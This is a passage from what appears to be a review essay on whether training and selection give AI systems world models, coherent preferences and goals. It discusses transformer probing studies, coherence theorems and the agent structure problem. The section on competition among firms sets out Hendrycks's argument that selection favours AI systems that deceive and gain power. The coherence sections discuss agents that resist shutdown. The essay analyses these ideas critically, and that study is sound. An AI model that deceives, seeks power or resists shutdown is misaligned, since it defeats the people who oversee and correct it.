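The Keplerian networks also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy on these orbits would therefore keep the network that fits curves and discard the one that represents forces. Other tasks should favor the Newtonian network. If a spacecraft fired its engine halfway through a run, a network fitting one ellipse to the last 100 positions would make errors until its input no longer included positions from before the burn, while the Newtonian network would need only two new positions.

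### Board games and the legal next move

Earlier tests had been more encouraging. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews several of them. One used a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contained a representation of the board, and researchers could change the network's moves by editing that representation. Other studies found similar representations in chess-playing networks, and representations of space and time in large language models.

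Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks differently, by training each one further on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the board, then checking whether it gave the same answer for any two games that had led to the same board. Their transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but a transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 after the same further training. Training on Othello seems to have made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart, since the score was 0.62 with it and 0.84 without.

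The networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the whole board, they often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal moves as the correct one.

The theorems about memory lead us to expect something like this. They require a system to distinguish two situations only if some task has different correct answers in them, and these networks only had to predict the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different moves later, but a transformer can reread the whole game before each prediction, so it doesn't have to store the difference for later.

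### The taxi network's map

In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each network received an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. The most accurate one was trained on random walks, and 99% of its turns were legal. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its outputs, the map contained many streets that don't exist, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map.

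Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Each intersection had its own activation pattern, and for 99.6% of intersections they could identify the taxi's position from these patterns at least 90% of the time. They also took 200 test scenes in which the taxi was one move from its destination and replaced the pattern for its intersection with that of another intersection, from which a different move led to the same destination. The network then made the right move for the new position in 93% of scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted the patterns of random intersections and none when they made no edit.

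The map also includes the effects of actions. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection and fed in a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%. This comes close to a world model in the full sense, though the world is small and each action in it has only one possible result.

The network still made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position. Its training rides began nine moves from the destination, while the test rides had a median distance of 32. The patterns for 4,516 intersections overlap in a small part of the network's activations. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the true position weakened, and interference from other intersections could produce an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct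 signal after every move, the share of test rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test that forced the taxi to take repeated detours, success rose from 63% to 72%, so a weak position signal explains only some of those failures.

The theorems infer a world model from competence, but the taxi network shows that a system can fail often and still contain a good model. The network also shows how recovering a model from a system's choices can go wrong when the system doesn't meet the theorems' premise. The tangled map was an attempt to infer the network's beliefs from its behaviour, and it mixed up errors about the streets with errors about the taxi's position.

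Another of the 2024 tests compared pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. The network should predict the same plausible continuations after either route, but it didn't in 94 of the 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected. Yet in all 146 pairs, its activations indicated the taxi's correct intersection after both routes.

The choice of training routes mattered most. In a network of the same size trained on slightly randomised shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections, and the network completed only 0.2% of the detours. This is probably because a driver who takes only good routes learns little about where bad turns lead. Both networks learned by predicting the next turn in Manhattan, so knowing only that about the selection process wouldn't be enough to tell which one had the map.

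Better performance didn't always mean a better map. A smaller network trained on random walks kept to legal turns on 96.7% of test rides, compared with 91.5% for the large one, although their maps were about equally good. The smaller network lost its place a third as often. Choosing between the two by score would have selected for reliable use of the map.

Letcher and colleagues found a much closer link in their simulated robot arms. They varied the size of the agent's network and compared the reward each agent earned with the error in the world model they recovered from it. The rank correlation was −0.98, so the agents that earned more reward almost always had better models. None of these agents met the 2025 theorem's premise, which suggests that competence and models can be connected even when the premise fails. But the larger networks may simply have been better at both earning reward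 and modeling the world, and all the agents were trained in the same way on the same four goals.

Large language models are harder to test, because nobody can list the states of their world. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to keep a simulated world running by turning the events of a story into correct changes to the world's state. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. So the models are weak in an area that matters for Richens and Everitt's causal theorem, which requires good decisions under a large class of interventions. Given the taxi network results, though, it would be rash to conclude that the models contain no causal model. Lepori and colleagues, cited in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026),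 argue that language models can form a representation from the text in their context and then fail to use it in later predictions.

### Evolution and accurate perception

Evolution has had far longer than any training run, but in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Chetan Prakash, Donald Hoffman and colleagues dispute the common assumption that it gave animals a roughly accurate view of their surroundings. They compare two strategies for an animal choosing between options based on what it senses. An animal using the "truth" strategy works out the most probable state of the world behind each sensation and picks the option whose most probable state has the highest payoff. An animal using the "fitness" strategy responds only to the average payoff that goes with each sensation.

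Suppose a bird chooses between a shiny bush and a dull one:

| | Most probable state | Other state | Payoff in most probable state | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny bush | Empty (60%), payoff 0 | Full of berries (40%), payoff 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Dull bush | A few berries (60%), payoff 3 | Empty (40%), payoff 0 | 3 | 1.8 |

The truth strategy picks the dull bush and earns 1.8 on average. The fitness strategy picks the shiny one and earns 4. The fitness strategy can never do worse, since it chooses the highest average payoff by definition. The theorem concerns how often it does strictly better. If every payoff function and every set of prior probabilities is equally likely, and the animal has $|X|$ possible sensations, the probability is at least

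$$\frac{|X| - 3}{|X| - 1}$$

This is 0.8 for 11 sensations and 0.98 for 101.

The comparison is unfair to accurate beliefs, however, because the losing bird's mistake is to discard its uncertainty and act as if the most probable state were certain. A bird that knew all the probabilities in the table could multiply them by the payoffs and would also choose the shiny bush. Accurate beliefs therefore do as well as the fitness strategy, as long as the animal uses all of them and they require no extra resources.

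Selection may not produce accurate beliefs even when they do as well as a simpler rule. A bird that has only the rule "prefer shiny bushes" does as well as one that knows about berries, and the rule takes less memory.

Marlene Berke and colleagues reply in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that perception usually serves many goals. Someone looking at a stick may want to burn it or to fight with it, and the stick doesn't look different when the goal changes. A perceptual system that represented only how well each stick would burn would be little help in a fight. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between systems tuned to payoff and accurate ones disappeared as the number of independent payoff functions grew.

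Prakash and colleagues consider one payoff function at a time. They let payoffs depend on the animal's condition and on what it is doing, so they could reply to Berke and colleagues that perception might retune itself whenever the goal changes. Berke and colleagues assume that perception can't retune itself this way, and that the goals depend on different features of the world. If every goal depended on the same feature, adding more goals would create no pressure to perceive anything else.

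Berke's assumptions seem more realistic for human vision, and they match the condition on tasks in Wentworth's repaired theorem. They may also apply to a neural network that uses the same early layers for many tasks, since those layers have to serve all of them. But both results concern only the perception of how things are, so neither bears directly on whether selection favours knowledge of what actions do.

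### Competition among firms and AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and among militaries will favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. His argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, which require that the systems vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others.

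None of this requires DNA, so the conditions can hold for software. How much we can predict from them depends on how strong the selection is. Suppose half the firms in an industry use an AI system that asks a person before spending money, and half use one that doesn't. If the second group grows by a factor of $1+s$ relative to the first each year, then after $t$ years the ratio of the second group to the first is $(1+s)^t$. After ten years, the systems that don't ask have 72% of the market if $s$ is 10%, and 52% if $s$ is 1%.

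Weak inheritance can cancel most of the effect of even a large advantage. Suppose the advantage is 10%, but each year half of each group replaces its system, choosing between the two kinds by coin toss. The share of systems that don't ask then levels off at about 52%, measured after each round of replacements.

Real AI systems probably lie between these cases. Developers often start from an earlier model's weights, reuse its training data and copy rivals' methods, all of which pass traits on. But they also change their training methods between generations, sometimes to remove a trait they dislike. It is also uncertain whether AI systems vary enough for selection to act on. Thousands of products may run on a handful of underlying models, and if those models are all equally honest, competition can't select for or against honesty.

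The choice of traits is the weakest part of the argument. Competition favors whatever makes a system spread, which depends on what buyers want and can observe. Deception helps a system spread if it makes the product look better and nobody finds out, but hurts if customers discover it and leave. Dog breeding is also a selection process, and over thousands of years breeders mostly selected animals that people could live with. Hendrycks answers that competitive pressure leaves developers little room to be selective, because one who holds back for safety falls behind one who doesn't.

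OpenAI's figures partly support both views. EconoTimes reports that in October the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. In a survey about hypothetical trade-offs, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. This demand creates strong pressure to develop useful agents, which supports Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will take over human work. But OpenAI also estimated that its researchers' effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly in response to a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that responds to incidents changes what it selects for, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

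Competition probably does more to satisfy the premises of the world-model theorems than to give agents any particular character. Buyers give the same agent many different jobs, which is roughly the condition under which Berke and colleagues found pressure for accuracy. But the market still rewards average performance, weighted by what buyers will pay for, so an agent could dominate it while knowing very little about rare situations.

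## Coherence theorems and what they say about goals

The world-model theorems take the agent's goal as given. Coherence theorems could support the claim that capable agents have goals, because they show that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Writers on AI risk usually defend those conditions by pointing out that an agent that breaks them can lose money and get nothing in return.

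Suppose an AI agent manages a household's electricity contract. It prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay £1 to switch to a supplier it prefers. Starting with A, it pays £1 to move to C, £1 to move to B, and £1 to move back to A. It now has the contract it started with and has spent £3. Anyone who can keep offering these switches can empty the household's account, and this kind of exploitation is called a money pump.

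Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument based on such cases. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The first premise is that certain theorems imply that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. The argument concludes that we will be able to represent such systems as maximising expected utility. People who make it typically add that these systems will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist shutdown. Thornley thinks the first premise is false because none of the theorems people cite has that implication.

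### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known of these theorems, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known chances. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
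- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might give X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and prefers Y to the gamble when the chance of X is small enough.

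The axioms let us construct the utilities. Suppose a better-behaved contract agent prefers A to B and B to C. Give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. The agent will be indifferent between B and a gamble that gives some chance of A and otherwise C. If that chance is 70%, B has a utility of 0.7. Now consider an even gamble between B and C. Independence lets us replace B with its equivalent gamble, which leaves a 35% chance of A and otherwise C. The utility is therefore 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0. We can reduce every lottery over the three suppliers to a gamble between A and C in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of A.

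The utility function is thus a compact record of preferences that the agent already had. The theorem doesn't show that the agent calculates with it, and it isn't about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect the axioms to exploitation by showing that an agent that breaks an axiom can end up worse off.

Bales (2023) notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that nobody has found an argument showing that agents who violate the continuity axiom suffer a guaranteed loss. Suppose the contract agent will never accept any added risk of a blackout in return for a lower price. It would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, just as it would to avoid a 10% risk. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

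### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which comes from statistics, does mention dominated strategies. Suppose the greenhouse grower has no weather forecast and must choose one of three rules:

| Rule | Trays lost on a cold day | Trays lost on a hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Run the heater | 0 | 4 |
| Run the fan | 4 | 0 |
| Leave both off | 3 | 3 |

A grower who tosses a coin to choose between the heater and the fan loses two trays on average in either kind of weather. Leaving both off always loses three, so the coin toss dominates it. Leaving both off is also never the best choice for a grower who tries to minimise expected losses. If the grower thinks a cold day has probability $p$, the expected losses are $4(1-p)$ for the heater, $4p$ for the fan and 3 for leaving both off. The heater is best when $p$ is at least 1/2 and the fan when it is at most 1/2, so the better of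 the two never has an expected loss above 2. If leaving both off lost only one tray, no mixture of the heater and the fan would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for any $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4.

In a finite problem like this one, the theorem is that a rule is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance. To prove this geometrically, we plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its losses in the two states. Mixing rules fills in the lines between the points and the area they enclose. Every undominated point lies on the lower-left edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the probabilities.

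The losses in the table already specify the grower's goal. The theorem takes these losses as given and derives probabilities, so at most it shows that an undominated agent acts as if it had beliefs. Thornley objects that the theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, and so can't show that agents must have them.

Shah replied in the comments that every theorem has assumptions, and that a plain-English summary needn't list them all. Another reader thought that, by the same reasoning, one could deny that there are any voting impossibility theorems, because Arrow's theorem has assumptions too. This part of the dispute is about words. According to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), Thornley and Shah agree that an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to follow dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising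 expected utility. For predictions about AI, the important question is whether selection produces agents with such preferences.

### From losing money to losing out in selection

Selection will remove an agent with circular preferences only if the agent encounters trades that lose it money, the loss lowers the score used for selection, and a better variant can arise.

Bales doubts that an agent gains much from being impossible to exploit. Someone who wants to run a money pump has to know the agent's preferences and control the things it wants. A swindler who can't do this can still lie to the agent, for example about tariffs, and coherent preferences give no protection against lies. Avoiding every possible money pump also takes a lot of computation, and developers could spend the same effort on making the agent better at its job.

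Bales also points out that successful institutions have the same weakness. Suppose a company's board has three members, who rank three plans as follows:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

A board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies' boards decide this way despite fierce competition, so presumably such cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

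Defenders of the coherence argument reply that cyclic preferences can hurt an agent's performance even without a swindler to exploit them. A robot vacuum cleaner that prefers the hall to the kitchen, the bedroom to the hall, and the kitchen to the bedroom will drive in circles until its battery runs out. If its manufacturer scores control programs by how much dirt they collect, this one will score lower than almost any other. The reply seems right, but only for cycles that occur in the tests and lower the program's score. Selection would not remove a cycle among three rooms that never appear together in the same test flat.

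Bales concludes that pressure to perform well probably pushes AI systems towards behaving like agents that nobody can exploit, especially in situations that they are likely to meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is a much weaker claim than saying that they will have a utility function over every possible lottery.

### An agent that cannot rank its options

Suppose a different contract agent has to choose between a cheap supplier, A, and a low-carbon supplier, B, and prefers neither. It may be indifferent or unable to rank them. If A then cuts its price by £1, an indifferent agent will prefer A. An agent that still has no preference has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

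This agent looks exploitable too. Suppose it starts with A and is offered B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. It is then offered A−, which is A with a £1 fee. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again, which leaves it with A and £1 less than it started with.

But its preferences don't require it to accept both offers. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A, it refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred A− to B.

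Thornley proves that the policy can't force the agent to act against its preferences in more complicated cases either, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and it prefers B to C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, so the agent has to take C. But because its strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A. An agent that had looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

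No utility function over contracts fits everything this agent may do. If it trades A for B, B's utility must be at least as high as A's. On another occasion, it might start with B and trade it for A−, so A−'s utility must be at least as high as B's. Together, these trades imply that A− is at least as good as A, but A− is worse. Each run of choices is still consistent with some utility function, so an observer who saw only one run couldn't tell that no single function fits them all. The agent must also remember what it has turned down to follow this policy.

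The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defended all four axioms in a 2022 book, but the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The argument for continuity also resembles the blackout example and involves no guaranteed loss. Shah's exchange with Thornley includes a small theorem that shows how easy it is to assume completeness without noticing. It concerns an agent that names a price for every possible switch between states of the world. If nobody can extract money from the agent by leading it through a cycle of switches, it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Thornley accepts the proof, but the agent's preferences are complete by construction, since it has a price for every switch. The result also rules out only cyclic preferences, while the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs transitivity, which is a stronger condition.

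A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, made the disputed claim precise: maximising expected utility is the only way to play a game without being dominated. The post proved that this is false in general.

### Committees and contracts

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can be described as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto, rather than as a single utility maximiser. Suppose someone prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse. This person behaves like a committee of two, in which one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off, and it stops when every further change would make some member worse off, a point economists call Pareto optimal.

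More generally, the argument covers any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. We can give each option one coordinate per committee member, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on every coordinate. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of coordinates that works. The pizza example needs two, and an ordinary utility maximiser needs only one. The committee describes the agent's behaviour, so the agent needn't contain separate parts that vote.

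Internal state naturally produces incomplete preferences. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. To describe this consistently, we have to split "in New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveller can never swap one for the other, so the traveller's preferences don't rank them. Financial markets work the same way, with the distribution of wealth among traders as the hidden state. Thornley's agent also fits, because having B after giving up A is a different state from having had B all along. Wentworth observes that selection pressures usually don't act against this kind of dependence on the past.

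Four years later Wentworth changed position. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, credit the AI safety researcher Nate Soares with the argument that the committee members would do better by making a contract. They imagine that John and David share a pizza and rank the toppings differently:

| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
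| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of evenings they start with mushroom and can swap only for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap only for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they never swap, and David's average score is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

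If they start with anchovy on three evenings out of four, the same deal lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. They can solve this by randomising, so that David gives way only a third of the time. They then have anchovy as often as they did without the deal, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on the remaining quarter of evenings. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

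Wentworth and Lorell conclude that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, it has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that only a utility maximiser has no such incentive. They call the argument intuitive, say it still needs a rigorous version, and list several weak points. For example, the members must expect the same offers, and they plan ahead when they make the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the planning could come from a designer, evolution or gradient descent instead.

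The argument seems to show less than they claim. Their committee loses out because it refuses every option it can't rank against what it already has. Thornley's agent may accept such options, so it could plan to swap mushroom for anchovy every time and anchovy for pepperoni a third of the time, and get the same gains without changing its preferences. Someone who saw only its choices might still say it had completed its preferences. But if the offers changed, the agent could make a new plan, while a committee bound by a contract might not be able to.

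The dispute matters in practice because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that such systems might have a reason to make their preferences complete.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, makes an objection that would apply even if all the axioms held. Take any policy at all. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the next action, and define

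$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can score more over the same number of steps. It therefore maximises this utility function. (If the agent's actions affect how long it keeps running, the score has to stay at 0 after the first departure. Otherwise the agent might do better by departing once to gain extra steps.)

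Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch as it happens, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. If someone moves to unplug it, it keeps twitching and doesn't resist. So an agent can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

The same construction undermines the money pump argument. Bales shows that an agent that pays to end up back where it started can count as a utility maximiser if we let its utilities depend on time. If the electricity agent wanted supplier C in February, B in March and A in April, and thought each switch worth £1, it got what it wanted. We can say that it was exploited only if we already assume that it cares about which supplier it has and how much money it has left, but not about the dates.

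Shah leaves open whether AI systems will have goals. An agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed, and Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot. But that is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

### Restricting utilities to outcomes

In 2019, Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called Shah's argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to let the utility function depend only on how things turn out, since many behaviours then no longer maximise any utility function.

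*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) makes this exact for a world without chance, where only the state at some final time matters. Suppose a robot can move from any room to any other at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it could finish in the hall but doesn't, so if its behaviour is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good a place to finish as the hall. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen. This holds for every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if all rooms are equally good, in which case every other behaviour is optimal too. The theorem is that a policy fails in this way exactly when its inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

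This result needs no swindler or trades, and it extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. It gives the claim some content, but not much. The robot would pass if it instead left the bathroom whenever it started there and otherwise stayed put. That behaviour is optimal if the bathroom is worth 0 and every other room is worth 1, but few people would worry about a robot with that goal.

Requiring the utility function to also be simple would help to exclude strange goals. Physical limits can justify this requirement. A robot that sees one of ten rooms at each step has $10^{100}$ possible histories of 100 steps, too many for any robot to store a separate arbitrary action for each. But simplicity alone doesn't exclude the twitching robot, whose whole policy fits in one line. Excluding strange goals therefore depends mainly on the restriction to outcomes, which needs its own justification.

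Wentworth offers two arguments in the discussion of the toy theorem. The older one is that developers will train AI systems to use resources such as money efficiently, because developers care about those resources and can measure them. Wentworth now prefers the argument that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans is optimising things far away from itself, and so must behave roughly like a maximiser of some utility function over those things. A commenter objected that a system drawn from the restricted set might well be dangerous, but that Wentworth gives no argument for the important step, which is that training will draw from that set.

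Wentworth's preferred justification doesn't answer this, because it starts from a system that already steers distant outcomes, which is close to what "goal-directed" means, and concludes that the system steers them consistently. The older justification does give a reason, but it is a prediction about developers.

The same disagreement resurfaced in 2026 in the comments under Shah's post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays did much to popularise coherence arguments, wrote that reinforcement learning grades later outcomes and so would remove any preference for running in circles, including the preferences over histories in Shah's construction. Another commenter replied that this is a good argument but makes two claims, first that training makes outcomes matter to the agent, and second that an agent to which outcomes matter will behave coherently. Only the second claim is a coherence argument,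 and the disagreement is about the first.

That commenter also imagined a class of teenagers who trade on a pretend stock market and care only about making the prices show their favourite numbers. They would leave easy profits for others to take. Someone else replied that these students would soon run out of money, and that students who traded for profit would then set the prices. Both seem right. Competition can make the market look coherent without changing what any student wants, but only if bankrupt students have to stop trading. If the teacher hands out new money every morning, the students will keep pushing prices towards their favourite numbers.

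Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a more modest connection. Grace uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Inconsistent preferences could create pressure to become more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and £1, and also between an apple and £2. It will then swap £2 for an apple and the apple for £1, losing £1 each time it repeats the trades, so it acts as if it doesn't care how much money it has. If it does care, it has a reason to correct one of the prices.

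But such corrections can leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Bales considers an agent with circular preferences that designs its successor. To break the circle, it has to drop one of its preferences, and the successor might then pay to swap C for A even though the original agent prefers C. The pressure also acts only on inconsistencies that make the agent lose something it cares about, just as training acts only on those that lower its score. If two routes to the charger are equally long, a robot that always takes the one on the left can keep doing so through any amount of training for speed.

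## Whether goal-directed behaviour requires a goal inside the system

A weather forecasting program contains a world model but does not pursue a goal. It could predict the effects of actions, such as how much rain would fall if a pilot seeded a cloud. To turn it into an agent, someone would have to add a rule for scoring the weather and a loop that tries out actions in the model and carries out the one that scores highest. The model of the atmosphere would be the same whether the rule favoured rain or sunshine.

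Behaviour might be better evidence of a goal than the presence of a world model. The agent structure problem is the question of whether a system that reliably brings about some outcome across many environments must contain a represented goal, a world model and a search over possible actions. *Agent structure problem*, a page of research notes, traces the question to a 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. It describes the expected answer, that such a system probably does contain them, as a "pre-formal conjecture".

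### What a solution would have to prove

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a version of the problem for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 bounty. The claim is that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

A search process, in this sense, accepts a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for each one it receives. It must also be separable, meaning that the only information passing between it and the rest of the system is the goal going in and the plan coming out. The world model, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, must be separable too. Because these are requirements on internal structure, Wentworth gives "zero credit" to the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem, which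 show only that a system behaves as if it had such parts.

The commenter Alex Flint proposed counterexamples. A virus steers a whole population towards coughing without planning anything. A computer programmed to wait 24 hours and then break into thousands of other machines has a large effect at a distance without a model of the world. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that neither is robust, since people can develop immunity or fix the security flaw, and the virus and the program can't respond. That seems right, but requiring robustness makes the premise much more demanding. A third commenter suggested that the right test is a thermostat that holds a room's temperature even when a hostile civilisation is trying to cool it.

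Flint also described an algorithm that plans without keeping a separate world model. It starts with a rough plan and repeatedly draws a random batch of possible world models. It scores each one by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in the models that fit well. Flint argues that in the long run this should reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like, even though the algorithm's memory never contains an overall picture of the world. If this works, good performance alone can't guarantee separable parts. But the algorithm needs more computation, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

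Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sketches what a theorem might look like. Take a large class of environments and a large class of policies, and run every policy in every environment for $T$ steps. Keep only the policies that fall short of ideal performance by at most $\varepsilon$ and have a description no longer than $L$. Suppose also that someone has defined a degree of agent structure, which is 0 for a lookup table and 1 for a policy made up of a world model, a planner and a representation of values. The hope is for a function $g$ such that

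$$\text{agent structure} \ge g(T, \varepsilon, L)$$

for every policy that survives, with $g$ rising towards 1 as the runs get longer and the limits on $\varepsilon$ and $L$ get tighter. ($L$ has to stay large enough for at least one true agent to fit.) Someone who knew the size of a trained network, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate how agent-like it must be inside.

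Altair doesn't call this a conjecture, because most of its terms, including the degree of agent structure, are still undefined. The environments also have to be varied enough. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy of keeping to the left-hand wall would always find the exit, even though nobody would call that policy an agent.

Even if the theorem were proved, it would show only that the surviving policies have goals, not that these are the goals they were selected for. Altair points out that a policy that scores well on one utility function may be trying to increase a different one that is similar enough.

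### The size of a lookup table

The limit on description length is there to exclude lookup tables. Any policy that doesn't randomise has an exact copy in the form of a table, which lists an action for every series of observations the agent could receive. If there are $k$ possible observations at each step, the table for $T$ steps has

$$k + k^2 + \dots + k^T$$

entries. Suppose a robot has a single bump sensor, which reports each second whether the robot has hit something, so that $k = 2$. For 20 seconds, the table has about 2.1 million entries, and with four possible moves it fits in half a megabyte. For 100 seconds it has about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ entries, which is more than 400 for every gram of the Earth's mass.

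Storing a separate answer for every possible input is even less feasible for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ possible inputs of three tokens. That is over 6,000 times the number of parameters in a language model with 20 billion parameters, so the model can't be storing a separate answer for each. A system of realistic size that does well over long and varied runs must exploit regularities in its environment.

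But a size limit doesn't show that the system plans towards a goal. The left-hand-wall rule is far shorter than any planner. Flint's algorithm would probably fit within the limit too, since it adds only a few lines to the models and plans that a conventional agent also needs.

Whether a planner saves space depends on how much the goal varies. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has four moves and can always detect which of 1,000 positions it is in. If it only ever has to reach its charger, it can store the best first move from each of the other 999 positions. That list is smaller than a planner, which would need a search routine and a 4,000-entry map giving the result of every move from every position. If the robot must be able to reach any position from any other, the lists would need 999,000 entries, and the planner would be much smaller.

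Pressure for small size therefore favours a planner when a system has to pursue many different goals, but in that case each goal arrives as an input. The robot with the map represents its current destination and uses it to choose moves, so it is structurally goal-directed while it carries out a request. It doesn't follow that it has any goal of its own. (A limit on computing time could even favour the lists, because looking up a move is faster than searching for one.)

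### Many goals for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a system's goal can't be inferred from its behaviour without assumptions about how the system turns goals into actions. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a "planner", meaning any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

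Suppose an office assistant program can either accept or decline each meeting invitation, and always accepts. It might prefer accepting or prefer declining, and there are only four ways to turn a preference into a choice:

| Planner | If it prefers accepting | If it prefers declining |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the preferred option | Accepts | Declines |
| Choose the other option | Declines | Accepts |
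| Always accept | Accepts | Accepts |
| Always decline | Declines | Declines |

Four of the eight combinations fit the observed behaviour, two for each preference. An observer who initially thought all eight equally likely would have learned something about the planner but nothing about the preference. Watching for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, every reward function is still compatible with the agent's policy.

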